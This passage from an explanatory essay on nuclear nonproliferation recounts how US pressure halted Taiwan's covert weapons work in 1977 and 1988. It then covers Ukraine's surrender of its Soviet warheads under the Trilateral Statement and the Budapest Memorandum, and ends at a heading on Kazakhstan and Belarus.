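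That last form of leverage has changed least since 1975. South Korea no longer needs an American loan to build a reactor, but it still needs someone to sell it fuel, and an enrichment plant of its own would weaken that leverage too. Dalton suspects that allies may wait for the 2028 US presidential election before deciding whether the old American policy is coming back.

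## Why did Taiwan stop twice, the second time without a defence treaty?

While American diplomats were pressing Park Chung-hee over his French plant, they were having much the same argument with Taiwan. Taiwan also had a defence treaty with the United States, signed in 1954, and its leaders also doubted it. But its enemy, Communist China, was far stronger than North Korea. The Chinese Nationalists under Chiang Kai-shek had retreated to the island in 1949 after losing the civil war, and they still claimed to be the government of all China. In October 1964 the Communist government tested an atomic bomb.

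### An institute and a reactor

Two years later Chiang began a secret seven-year project to lay the technical groundwork for nuclear weapons, as Cheung reports in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* (2025). The defence ministry's Chungshan research institute ran it. In June 1966 Hsu Cho-yun, a history professor with good contacts in the security bureaucracy, told the US embassy that Chiang was the driving force and that a vice minister of defence thought the project "impractical", according to an embassy cable in Burr's *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976* (1999). Taiwan planned to spend $140 million, partly on reactors from the West German company Siemens. That purchase fell through, apparently because Chiang's science adviser, Wu Ta-you, persuaded him that the project cost too much and would lead to a confrontation with the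 United States.

The work went on behind a civilian front, the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER), which the Federation of American Scientists places inside the same security perimeter as Chungshan. In 1969 Canada sold INER a 40-megawatt research reactor of the type Park later tried to buy. The reactor started up in April 1973. It ran on natural uranium and used heavy water, which absorbs few neutrons, so Taiwan could make plutonium without enriching uranium.

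American intelligence analysts estimated in November 1972 that the reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. They thought Taiwan wanted the ability to make a bomb but would probably not test or stockpile bombs, because its leaders would hesitate to endanger their ties with the United States. The estimate is the earliest document in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr 2007).

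Taiwan still needed a reprocessing plant, and the United States repeatedly obstructed its efforts to get one. The Nixon administration refused to sell it one in 1969. In early 1973 the West German foreign ministry stopped a sale by the firm Uhde after American diplomats urged it to. The US ambassador in Taipei meanwhile warned Taiwan's foreign minister, Shen Chang-huan, that a small plant of marginal value could put Taiwan's whole nuclear power industry at risk.

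Taiwan's diplomatic position also gave the United States an unusual role in policing its nuclear activities. Taiwan signed the NPT in 1968 but lost China's seat at the United Nations to Beijing in 1971, after which the IAEA dealt only with Beijing on Chinese matters. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, safeguards in Taiwan are based on a three-way agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA.

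### Chiang Ching-kuo's pledges, 1976 to 1978

In mid-1976 American embassies in Europe picked up signs that Taiwan was again negotiating for a reprocessing plant, and the IAEA's head of safeguards found reason to suspect secret reprocessing work at INER. In September the US ambassador, Leonard Unger, demanded that no reprocessing take place on the island. Taiwan's government replied on 12 September that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". Premier Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son, made the same promise to Unger in person and then in public, and offered to host American scientists at Taiwan's expense. But by January 1977 the State Department had learned that INER was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing technology.

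A team of American experts inspected the institute that month. After they explained how restrictive American policy had become, INER's leaders "sat in deep silence for several minutes". The team worried about heavy water production and a "hot laboratory", a shielded facility that could separate small quantities of plutonium. In March an official who was probably an IAEA inspector reported that the pond holding the reactor's used fuel had an exit that safeguards did not cover. The agency had found no missing fuel, but Jimmy Carter's administration no longer wanted to rely on promises.

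The US demands of 26 March 1977 went much further than anything the United States asked of Park. Taiwan was to suspend the reactor, send all its plutonium to the United States, end work on enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water production, and avoid any activity that the United States, after consultation, judged useful for a nuclear explosive. Chiang accepted in April. INER closed the hot laboratory and shut down the reactor, and Taiwan ended its reprocessing contract. The shutdown was described as "routine maintenance", and only a few INER officials knew that this was a cover story.

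*The Taiwan Research Reactor*, a State Department cable of December 1977, set out the American conditions for restarting the reactor. Taiwan would pay to prepare all the reactor's used fuel and ship it to a site chosen by the United States. Until then, the IAEA would seal the fuel in dry storage. American officials would keep "unlimited access" to every nuclear facility on the island, and they reviewed the institute's research programme item by item. In return, the United States offered to help convert the reactor to low-enriched fuel, from which plutonium is harder to obtain, and to supply that fuel. The reactor restarted in 1978.

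That summer another American team found research into enriching uranium with lasers, and suspected a secret enrichment programme at Chungshan. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, wrote to Chiang, who had become president in May. In the letter, which is in the State Department's *Follow-up to Nuclear Team Visit* (1978), Vance conceded that Taiwan had not deliberately evaded the agreement, but warned that another such case would make the United States consider ending all nuclear exports. He said he already doubted whether the United States could support a pending licence for new power reactors. Unger was also to complain that a laboratory designed to make plutonium metal had not changed its purpose in fifteen months.

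Unger had never seen Chiang so annoyed. Chiang told him that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". Within a week, Chiang nevertheless wrote to Vance that his government had "no intention whatsoever to develop nuclear weapons or a nuclear device".

It is doubtful whether Taiwan stopped in these years. An American intelligence briefing that autumn found no evidence of a weapons development programme. But Chang Hsien-yi, an army officer with an American doctorate in nuclear engineering, had returned to INER in 1977 to lead work on computer codes for simulating nuclear explosions, which inspectors looking for plutonium were unlikely to detect. *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, published by the Institute for Science and International Security, presents the findings of David Albright and Andrea Stricker's 2018 book and describes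 the secret agreement of 1977 as forcing only a temporary halt. The agreement's wording was loose in places, and the reactor, its scientists and most of its used fuel all stayed in Taiwan.

### What replaced the treaty

Just over three months after Vance asked Chiang to accept his words "as those of a friend", Carter announced on 15 December 1978 that the United States would recognise the government in Beijing from 1 January 1979. The Nautilus Institute's *1978 CINCPAC China Assessment*, from an American military command history, reports that all American forces would leave Taiwan by 30 April 1979 and that the defence treaty would end by 1 January 1980.

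The United States ended its guarantee to Taiwan for the sake of relations with Beijing, which had also been its reason for demanding nuclear restraint. Burr finds that the Nixon and Ford administrations watched Taiwan's nuclear work so closely because a Taiwanese bomb could have wrecked those relations or started a war. Unger had written in early 1977 that Taiwan's nuclear behaviour would probably depend on how secure it felt. In January 1979 a senior official told a defence symposium in Taipei that Taiwan needed nuclear weapons, adding that "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer". Others at the meeting strongly disagreed, and American inspectors who came in May found INER's staff "highly cooperative".

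Congress tried to fill the gap with the Taiwan Relations Act, which Carter signed in April 1979. Under the Act, the United States supplies Taiwan with defensive arms and keeps the capacity to resist any use of force against the island. The Act declares any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by non-peaceful means "of grave concern" to the United States. If Taiwan is in danger, the president must inform Congress, and together they decide what to do. The Act does not oblige the United States to defend Taiwan, and it leaves open whether the United States would fight. This policy, known as strategic ambiguity, is meant to deter Beijing from attacking and Taipei from provoking an attack.

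Taiwan lost less legal protection than it might seem when the defence treaty ended, because the United States had promised only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". The Taiwan Relations Act is in one respect harder to end, since only Congress can repeal it, whereas Carter ended the treaty by giving a year's notice without a Senate vote. But Taiwan lost its American garrison, the joint planning that went with it and a public promise that Beijing had to take seriously. By the definitions used for the other cases, the Act combines a security assurance with a continuing reward of arms.

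The value of that reward depended on who was president and how much he wanted China's goodwill. In January 1982 Ronald Reagan refused to sell Taiwan the advanced fighter it had asked for, after Beijing complained. A former member of the State Department's Taiwan staff argued in the Taipei Times (2007) that the refusal broke the spirit of the Taiwan Relations Act and perhaps its letter. In August 1982 Reagan signed a communiqué with China in which the United States said it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually, but he privately assured Taiwan that he had set no date for ending them. According to the Global Taiwan Institute, a Washington think tank, he also qualified the communiqué in a secret memo that was not made public until 2019.

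### Chang Hsien-yi and the shutdown of 1988

In 1985 the military's chief, General Hau Pei-tsun, ordered INER to become able to produce nuclear weapons within three to six months of a decision to do so. Taiwan's commanders believed they could hold out against a Chinese invasion for about that long. According to Albright and Stricker, the designers planned a small weapon that a Taiwanese-built fighter would carry inside a modified fuel tank. American companies and officials had helped Taiwan develop the aircraft without knowing of this planned use. Taiwan had decided early on not to conduct a full nuclear test, and relied on computer simulations and experiments with high explosives. It also began building a fairly large secret plant to separate plutonium.

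The material for that plant was accumulating openly. Taiwan and the United States had agreed in June 1982 to move all the reactor's used fuel to America, but they disagreed over technical details and how to split the cost. *Taiwan Research Reactor TRR Spent Fuel* (1986), a State Department memo by John Negroponte, reported that some 2,000 used fuel rods were still in storage in Taiwan, that the reactor was adding 180 a year, and that the whole removal would cost about $100 million. A year after Hau's order, Negroponte called the research programme acceptable and the safeguards adequate.

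The United States learned more from an informant, Chang Hsien-yi, than from inspections. Chang was by now a colonel and INER's deputy director. He told Cheung that the CIA first telephoned him around 1970, when he was studying in Tennessee, and that he turned down an invitation to lunch. He agreed to talk in 1980 and became a regular informant in 1984. Every few months he met a case officer called "Mark" in safe houses around Taipei, where he answered questions, checked other intelligence and handed over photographs of documents. Chang says he feared a war with China, whose leader, Deng Xiaoping, had warned that he would use force if Taiwan acquired nuclear weapons.

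In January 1988 the CIA took Chang and his family to the United States. President Chiang Ching-kuo died the same month. Albright and Stricker think that the Reagan administration had already decided to act in 1987, because it feared that Hau might seize power when Chiang died and order the production of nuclear weapons. The new president, Lee Teng-hui, was a civilian with reformist ideas and little hold on the army. American officials visited INER, confronted the government with evidence that it could not plausibly deny, and had Lee sign a renunciation of nuclear weapons research.

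This time the Americans insisted that the equipment be removed. Taiwan shut down the Canadian reactor for good and sent the reactor's heavy water to the United States. It filled the secret plant with concrete, using about fifty trucks. The main steps took less than a year, though shipping out most of the used fuel took longer. Taiwan had not separated any plutonium at the plant, so the claim that it was close to a bomb needs qualification. It had worked on everything else for two decades but had not yet reached its three-to-six-month target.

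### Was there an offer at all?

The American documents from 1976 to 1978 contain very little that could be called a reward. The United States offered to help with fuel conversion, let the reactor restart and keep selling nuclear equipment and fuel, most of which Taiwan already had. Neither of the two State Department cables contained an offer of arms or troops, or a promise of defence. In 1988 the main thing Taiwan got for closing its programme was keeping its relationship with the United States, on which it depended.

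Taiwan depended on the United States in several ways. Reactors fuelled with enriched uranium generated about half of the island's electricity in the mid-1980s, and the United States could cut off the fuel. The United States was also Taiwan's largest export market and its main source of advanced weapons. It had not promised to send forces to defend Taiwan, but Beijing had to allow for the possibility that it would. If Taiwan had continued its weapons programme and the United States had withdrawn its support, Taiwan would have faced China alone during the months when it had given China a reason to attack but could not yet deter an attack. Albright and Stricker conclude that Taiwan gave way to leverage it could not resist, even though it did not fully trust the United States and its conflict with China was no closer to being resolved.

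Taiwan's second shutdown, without a defence treaty, is hard to reconcile with the view that only visible protection keeps an ally from seeking the bomb. Wilshusen (1997), in *Do U.S. security commitments discourage nuclear proliferation?*, compared Taiwan with South Korea and argued that once the United States could not send forces back to Taiwan without ruining its relations with China, it could do little more than slow Taiwan's progress. The order of 1985 supports him, since Taiwan was working towards a weapon six years after the troops left. But the shutdown has lasted for more than thirty-five years without an American garrison. Lanoszka counts Taiwan as a case where coercion did suppress a weapons programme, but adds that the United States found it difficult even with an ally so isolated and dependent. That is fair, since it took five rounds of protest between 1973 and 1988.

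Lanoszka also asks how a threat to abandon an ally can cure a fear of abandonment. In Taiwan's case, part of the answer is that the Americans mostly threatened something else. Vance wrote about export licences and did not mention withdrawing protection, so Chiang could give way without feeling more exposed to China. Taiwan was also easy to watch. The United States could send inspectors almost anywhere on the island, and it had at least one spy there in the 1970s, before Chang began working for the CIA.

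So Taiwan is a weak example of inducement if that means a new benefit given in exchange for renunciation. It is better described as a case of pressure on a state that depended on American support, but the pressure worked only because the United States had provided something valuable for decades and kept providing it afterwards. If the Reagan administration had ended arms sales in 1988, it would have given Taiwan a strong reason to restart its weapons programme and lost one of its means of stopping it.

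People in Taiwan still argue about whether they got a bad bargain. Alexander Huang, a strategist at Tamkang University, told Cheung that he considers Chang a traitor, because the weapons would have been useful in bargaining with Beijing. Su Tzu-yun, of the government-funded Institute for National Defense and Security Research, thinks that precision missiles can now destroy a landing force, which is what Taiwan's planners wanted small nuclear weapons to do. Taiwan buys such missiles from the United States, and China spends about thirteen times as much as Taiwan on defence. Taiwan closed its last power reactor in May 2025, so a threat to withhold fuel would no longer have much effect, but it needs American arms more than it did in 1988.

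## What did Ukraine receive for the Soviet warheads on its soil?

South Korea and Taiwan bargained over plants and laboratories, but Ukraine already had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its soil when it became independent in December 1991 as the Soviet Union broke up. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011), by an American diplomat who worked on the negotiations, lists 176 intercontinental missiles in silos: 46 SS-24s with ten warheads each and 130 older SS-19s with six. Ukraine also had 44 long-range bombers that carried nuclear cruise missiles. In all, it had about 1,900 strategic warheads, the long-range kind meant for the United States, which was more than Britain, France and China had combined. The arsenal also included about 2,500 tactical warheads, for use on or near a battlefield.

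In July 1990, while Ukraine was still a Soviet republic, its parliament, the Rada, declared that it would not accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons. The 1986 disaster at the Chornobyl power station had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear, and politicians thought that a non-nuclear Ukraine would find it easier to leave the Soviet Union. The promise later weakened Ukraine's bargaining position, because its diplomats were seeking compensation for something the Rada had offered to do without it.

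### Who could launch the missiles

At the end of December 1991, the leaders of the former Soviet republics agreed that the Russian president would decide on any use of nuclear weapons, in agreement with the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In practice, only Boris Yeltsin had the briefcase and the code that unlocked the launch system. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, had a hotline for consultation. He asked Ukrainian specialists for a button that would block a launch, but they could not make one. Instead, he shared a spoken code with General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, the commander of the missile army in Ukraine. Mikhtyuk was not to carry out a launch order from Moscow without it.

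The historian Mariana Budjeryn, author of *Inheriting the Bomb*, calls this arrangement a procedural veto because it rested entirely on Mikhtyuk's loyalty (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, *The Disintegration of the USSR*, 2025). Ukraine could probably have stopped a launch from its territory, but it could not have ordered one. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, concludes that the arsenal could not have deterred anyone, and quotes an official US history according to which nobody denied that launch authority "remained in Moscow".

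Until the autumn of 1993, American officials assumed that Russian guards controlled the bunkers where the warheads were stored. Ukrainian officials then told them that the only Russian forces in the country belonged to the Black Sea Fleet. Russian officials confirmed this and did not seem worried. Their officers had served with the Ukrainian commanders in the Soviet missile forces and trusted them, but not completely, since the Russians had removed the firing devices from the stored warheads. Budjeryn had written in her book that Moscow controlled the central depots, but she accepted the correction after reading a book by a former Ukrainian missile commander. She thinks physical custody of the warheads gave Ukraine more freedom of choice than most accounts allow, but doubts that it changed Ukrainian leaders' calculations.

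Ukraine itself guarded enough fissile material for well over a thousand weapons. Most states seeking the bomb lack such material, so this matters for the argument over whether Ukraine could have become a nuclear power.

### What keeping them would have taken

Shortly after independence, senior officers of the missile army met for a day with foreign and defence ministry officials to work out what an independent nuclear force would need. Ukraine would have to develop its own launch system. The warheads had a service life of ten to fifteen years at most, and many of the warheads and missiles would reach the end of their service lives by the late 1990s. The warheads also needed fresh tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion and decays over time. Ukraine had no test site and no data from Soviet tests, so it could not be sure that ageing or rebuilt warheads would work. The officials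 estimated the cost at billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, while the economy was collapsing.

Replacing the warheads would have been harder still. Ukraine mined uranium but could neither enrich it nor reprocess used fuel, and it got no further than a feasibility study for an enrichment plant. It was much better equipped to make missiles. Its factories had produced 70 per cent of the Soviet Union's land-based strategic missiles, including the SS-24, although the SS-19s depended on Russian plants for maintenance. The warheads needed regular servicing by their Russian manufacturers. *Security for Disarmament* (Budjeryn, 2018) introduces Ukrainian documents showing that the country's leaders worried Russia could use this dependence against them.

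The government never published its review. Pifer suggests that it may have feared weakening its bargaining position. This is plausible, because Ukraine could expect less in return for the arsenal if others knew it could not afford to keep it.

The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* argues from American, British, German and UN archives that Ukraine could have operated the weapons and that they would have improved its security. American officials in 1993 also thought Ukraine might be able to gain independent launch control, though they considered Russia's warnings about it exaggerated. With the warheads in its custody and a large missile industry, Ukraine could quite possibly have built a small force. But this would have taken years, during which Russia would have had a reason to attack and Ukraine no reliable means of deterring it. Taiwan had faced the same problem with China.

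### From Lisbon to Massandra

The United States wanted Russia to be the only nuclear power to emerge from the Soviet Union. A few officials in George H. W. Bush's administration thought a nuclear Ukraine might be a useful hedge against a resurgent Russia. Secretary of State James Baker disagreed, and nobody in the government challenged him.

Ukraine received nothing for its tactical warheads, which went first. It had agreed to send them all to Russia by 1 July 1992. In March Kravchuk halted the transfers, saying he had no guarantee that Russia was dismantling the weapons, and Baker hinted publicly that American aid depended on their resuming. They resumed within a month, after Russia agreed to let Ukrainians monitor the dismantling. On 6 May, in Washington, Kravchuk told reporters that about half the weapons had left. The next day he said that all had gone except those of the Black Sea Fleet.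 Either his defence ministry or the Russians had not kept him informed. After this episode, Ukrainian officials were determined to control how the strategic warheads left.

The strategic weapons fell under START I, a treaty of July 1991 that limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 strategic warheads each. By the end of that year the Soviet Union had dissolved. On 23 May 1992 the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed the Lisbon Protocol, which made the four former Soviet republics jointly responsible for the Soviet Union's obligations under the treaty. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also undertook to join the NPT as non-nuclear states "in the shortest possible time". In an accompanying letter to Bush, Kravchuk promised to eliminate every nuclear weapon in Ukraine within seven years. Ukraine gained formal recognition as a successor to the Soviet Union,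 but the terms on which it would give up the weapons were not yet settled.

Kravchuk's government wanted a binding American commitment to Ukraine's security, and Budjeryn's documents show that its diplomats worked hard for one in 1992 and 1993. Baker had little enthusiasm for any security pledge because he expected other former Soviet states to ask for the same. James Timbie, a State Department adviser, proposed a document for Ukraine that would restate promises the United States had already made. One was its pledge not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the NPT, which would cover Ukraine automatically once it joined. The others were promises made to every signatory of the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a declaration of principles on European security. Baker agreed on condition that the United States took on no new obligations. Neither the Bush nor the Clinton administration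 wanted a treaty that would need the Senate's approval, and the Americans firmly refused when Ukraine's deputy foreign minister, Borys Tarasyuk, proposed one in July 1993.

Meanwhile, the Rada was becoming less willing to give up the weapons. Many deputies argued that Ukraine owned them as a successor state and should have a temporary nuclear status until it had dismantled them. In July 1993 the Rada adopted a foreign policy doctrine reflecting this view by 226 votes to 15. Russian diplomats replied that the NPT had no such category, and that a state which owned nuclear weapons could not join as a non-nuclear one. American officials mostly avoided the argument, but they agreed that Ukraine had a right to the commercial value of the uranium in the warheads. Also in July, the Russian parliament voted unanimously that Sevastopol, Ukraine's main naval port in Crimea, was Russian. Yeltsin's government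 distanced itself from the vote, but the vote strengthened the case of the Ukrainian deputies who wanted to keep the weapons.

Yeltsin and Kravchuk met at Massandra, in Crimea, in early September 1993 and announced a settlement. Ukraine would sell Russia its share of the Black Sea Fleet, and Russia would cancel $2.5 billion of Ukraine's energy debt. Ukraine would also send all the warheads to Russia within two years after the Rada ratified START I, and receive reactor fuel made from their uranium. The deal collapsed almost at once. Critics in Kyiv accused Kravchuk of giving up too much for too little. The Russians accused the Ukrainians of altering the text, because Kravchuk's foreign policy adviser had reportedly deleted the word "all" from the promise to transfer the weapons.

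### The Trilateral Statement

Clinton's officials had been content to leave the matter to Russia and Ukraine, but after Massandra they took charge of it. They had already begun to offer more in June, when they stopped insisting that the Rada ratify START I before Ukraine could receive American money for dismantling weapons, and asked only that Ukraine start removing warheads from its missiles. In October Warren Christopher, the new secretary of state, went to Kyiv and talked at length about economic aid, to show that American interest in Ukraine would continue after the warheads were gone.

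On 18 November the Rada ratified START I with so many conditions that the United States and Russia refused to accept the ratification. The Rada claimed ownership of the weapons, rejected the promise to join the NPT quickly, and suggested that Ukraine had to eliminate only 36 per cent of its launchers and 42 per cent of its warheads. It also demanded security guarantees, money, and compensation for the tactical warheads already removed. A former Ukrainian diplomat later told Pifer that the resolution had usefully set out Ukraine's terms. Pifer wonders whether Kravchuk and the Rada were playing good cop and bad cop. When he asked a former senior Ukrainian official about this in 2019, the official avoided answering.

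American, Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Washington on 3 and 4 January 1994 and agreed on nearly everything. Ukraine was willing to send all the warheads to Russia by 1 June 1996, but for domestic reasons did not want to publish the date. Russia was willing to pay for the tactical warheads, but did not want other former Soviet republics to learn of it and ask for the same. The Americans suggested putting both points in private letters between the presidents instead of in the agreement.

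Clinton stopped in Kyiv on 12 January and found Kravchuk having second thoughts. Clinton warned that backing out would jeopardise Kravchuk's welcome in Moscow and could seriously damage relations with the United States. Kravchuk gave way, and the three presidents signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow on 14 January.

### What the warheads fetched

According to Pifer, Ukraine wanted to settle four issues: its security, the value of the uranium, the cost of dismantling, and the conditions under which the weapons would leave. The table lists the money and materials Ukraine was promised for the uranium and the dismantling, along with the wider American aid that came with them.

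| Reward | From | Amount and date |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel for the uranium in the strategic warheads | Russia | Fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium within ten months of January 1994, the rest as the warheads left |
| Debt relief for the tactical warheads | Russia | $400–520 million, agreed in February 1994 |
| Dismantling of missiles, silos and bombers | United States | At least $175 million promised in January 1994; by March, $177 million committed and $175 million more intended |
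| Economic aid | United States | About half of a planned $700 million (March 1994) that also covered dismantling; $200 million in new aid for 1995 (November 1994) |

The fuel came from the warheads. Russian plants would remove their highly enriched uranium, dilute it to the low enrichment that power reactors use, and send it back as fuel rods, less the cost of the work. Russia's atomic energy ministry could not afford to start, so the United States advanced it $60 million against a contract to buy diluted uranium for American reactors. According to the National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024), the rods supplied Ukraine with electricity for the next decade.

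The debt relief cost Russia less than it appears to. Ukraine owed $1.5 to 2 billion for natural gas, and Strobe Talbott, Clinton's envoy, had pointed out to the Russians that they had little prospect of collecting the money.

The American dismantlement money came from the Nunn-Lugar programme, named after the two senators who launched it in 1991 to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons. The *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) put the programme's pledges to the four republics at nearly $800 million. By March 1994, the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1994) listed $352 million as committed or intended for Ukraine. This money served more to cover costs than to pay for the weapons, since Ukraine would otherwise have had to pay for destroying them. The *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994) itemise a further $200 million announced that November, including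 a $72 million energy grant and $25 million in food credits.

Excluding the fuel and the aid announced in November, these promises were worth $1.1 billion to $1.2 billion. That is small compared with what a nuclear force would have cost, and the United States would probably have given some of the economic aid anyway. But Ukraine did receive these benefits, because the two sides delivered in steps. Warheads and fuel rods moved at the same time, on monthly schedules, and Ukrainian experts watched the Russians take the warheads apart. Either side could stop if the other did. In May 1996 a dispute over the debt relief nearly held up the last shipments, but the two governments settled it, and the final two trains left on 31 May, one day before the secret deadline. Ukraine destroyed its last missile silo in October 2001.

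Ukraine could not enforce the security promises by holding back warheads, because the promise to respect its borders would only be tested after the warheads were gone.

### The Budapest Memorandum, clause by clause

Ukraine still had to join the NPT. Leonid Kuchma, a former rocket factory director, defeated Kravchuk in the presidential election of July 1994 and pressed the Rada to approve accession. The Rada did so on 16 November by 301 votes to 8, but again described Ukraine as an owner of nuclear weapons. Belenkina and Zsámboki note in *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum* that the law was also to take effect only once the nuclear powers had given security guarantees in an international legal document. Russia objected to the wording on ownership. American officials resolved this by having Kuchma attach a diplomatic note, finished only hours before the ceremony, stating that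 Ukraine was joining as a non-nuclear state.

On 5 December 1994, at a European security summit in Budapest, Kuchma handed over the papers and then signed the six-clause *Memorandum on Security Assurances* (1994) with Clinton, Yeltsin and the British prime minister, John Major.

In clause 1 of the memorandum, the three powers reaffirm their commitment to respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders. The memorandum omits the January statement's wording that borders could change only by peaceful and consensual means.

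Clause 2 repeats the UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force. It adds that none of the three powers' weapons will ever be used against Ukraine "except in self-defense or otherwise in accordance with the Charter". The exception is standard in such texts, but it means the clause gives little protection against a government prepared to call its attack self-defence.

Clause 3 forbids economic coercion meant to subordinate Ukraine's sovereign rights to another state's interests. Ukraine was vulnerable to such pressure because it depended on Russian gas, and Russia had sometimes reduced the supply. Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* points out that Ukraine did not invoke the memorandum even in 2013, when Russia used trade sanctions to discourage it from signing an agreement with the European Union.

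Only Clause 4 promises help. It commits the three powers to seek immediate UN Security Council action to assist Ukraine if it becomes the victim of aggression, or of a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used". An invasion with only conventional weapons does not meet this condition. Even after a nuclear attack, the three powers would only have to ask for action from the Council, where Russia has a veto. The clause closely follows a 1968 Security Council resolution that covered non-nuclear members of the NPT.

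In clause 5 the three powers promise not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine or any other non-nuclear member of the NPT, unless that state attacks them or their allies in association with a nuclear-armed state. This was already American policy.

Under clause 6, all four signatories promise to consult one another if anything puts these commitments in doubt. The January statement had no such clause, and Ukraine valued it highly because it seemed to provide a way to settle disputes. But the clause sets no deadline and does not say who should call the meeting or what should follow if the consultation fails. When a consultation was held in Paris after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, was in the city but did not attend, Budjeryn recalled in an interview with Connecticut Public (2022).

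In the first five clauses of the Budapest Memorandum, the United States, Russia and Britain "reaffirm" existing commitments, as Baker had wanted. Only the duty to consult was new. France and China gave Ukraine similar assurances separately, so it had assurances from all five nuclear-weapon states, but none had committed to defend it.

### "Assurances" in English, "guarantees" in Russian and Ukrainian

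The English title of the memorandum refers to "security assurances". The Russian and Ukrainian titles use *garantii* and *harantii*, which mean guarantees, and the three texts are equally valid. American officials chose "assurances" because they used "guarantee" for the commitment to NATO allies and did not want to imply that Ukraine was getting the same. Pifer later explained, according to Hoffman's *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*, that "we were not prepared to extend a military commitment".

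Russian and Ukrainian each use one word for both "guarantee" and "assurance". When the delegations compared the three versions of the Trilateral Statement in January 1994, the Americans therefore read a statement into the formal negotiating record that "guarantee" in the Russian and Ukrainian texts was to be understood in the sense of the English "assurance". Both other delegations confirmed this. The American statement suggests that the negotiators knew exactly what they were and were not promising, although Hoffman describes the mismatch as deliberate imprecision.

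The public had no record of the negotiators' understanding to consult. According to the record of the three presidents' meeting that January, one of them said that Russia and the United States would give "full guarantees of security". The negotiators' understanding also concerned the January statement, not the memorandum that the leaders signed eleven months later, so a lawyer could argue that it does not apply to the memorandum. That argument would gain Ukraine little, because the word "guarantees" is in the memorandum's title, while its clauses refer to commitments and obligations, none of which requires anyone to fight.

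Whether the memorandum is legally binding is less clear. American lawyers worked to keep its commitments political rather than legal. Ukraine treated it as a treaty, published it in a collection of its international treaties, and registered it with the UN in October 2014, after Russia had broken it.

### The case for keeping the weapons

The best-known argument against disarming Ukraine came from the American political scientist John Mearsheimer, in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 1993. He wrote that Ukraine "cannot defend itself against a nuclear-armed Russia with conventional weapons". He also thought that no state, including the United States, would give it a meaningful guarantee, and he named the Black Sea Fleet and Crimea as likely causes of conflict. He was right about the guarantee and Crimea, as the 1994 Budapest Memorandum committed no state to defend Ukraine and Russia seized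 Crimea in 2014.

The leading advocate in Kyiv of keeping the weapons was Yuriy Kostenko, the environment minister, who also led Ukraine's side in the talks with Russia. He argued that the weapons made Ukraine's territory safer even though it could not fire them, and he has since written a book arguing that Ukraine could have got a better deal. After the Trilateral Statement, Ivan Zayetz, who led the opposition group Narodna Rada, said that Kravchuk had "shamefully surrendered to American and Russian pressure", according to the Deseret News' *3-Way Pact Sets Stage for Ukraine Disarmament*. A poll in mid-1994, when the Russian parliament was openly claiming a Ukrainian city, found about 30 per cent of Ukrainians in favour of keeping the weapons.

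Ukraine's foreign ministry concluded in February 1993 that keeping the weapons would do far more harm than good. Responsible Statecraft (2023), drawing on Budjeryn, cites isolation and prohibitive cost as the reasons. According to Pifer, isolation would have meant no partnership with the United States or NATO, no large-scale Western aid, and no American and European support for loans from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Russia would not have accepted a nuclear Ukraine either, and could have cut off gas and warhead servicing. In Budjeryn's summary, a Ukraine that had kept the weapons "would not be the same country it is today but with nuclear weapons". This is a strong reply to Mearsheimer, whose case depends on Ukraine getting through the years before its deterrent worked, while its economy was collapsing and both Russia and the West opposed it.

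It is a weaker reply to Kostenko, who could accept it and still say that Ukraine got too little for the warheads. Ukraine had some bargaining power. Russia would not bring START I into force until Ukraine joined the NPT. The United States wanted to move on to a second treaty with deeper cuts, and needed a good result before the 1995 conference that would decide whether to extend the NPT indefinitely. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) reports research by a scholar named Bogden, who found that American officials blocked Ukraine's attempts to trade the arsenal for real guarantees and lobbied European governments to keep Ukraine out of security arrangements that did not involve NATO.

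More delay might have brought Ukraine more money, as it had since 1992, but it was much less likely to bring a defence commitment. Two American administrations had refused even to send the Senate a treaty on the subject, and American officials hoped to build a partnership with Russia. Ukraine's leaders also did not act as though a defence commitment were essential. Budjeryn found no widespread fear in Kyiv in the early 1990s that Russia would start a major war, and the most outspoken advocate of keeping the weapons seemed more concerned with deterring the United States than Russia. Pifer thinks that if Ukraine's leaders had seriously believed Russia might invade, they might well have decided differently.

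## What did Kazakhstan and Belarus get, and how has it served them since?

Kazakhstan and Belarus signed their own memorandums in Budapest on the same day as Ukraine, and received the same assurances from the same three powers. The memorandums can't have persuaded them to disarm, because Kazakhstan had joined the NPT a year earlier, in December 1993, and the Belarusian parliament had voted to join in February 1993. According to the Clinton Library, the three powers decided to sign for all three countries once it was clear that Ukraine would join the treaty at the summit.

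### The test site and the missiles

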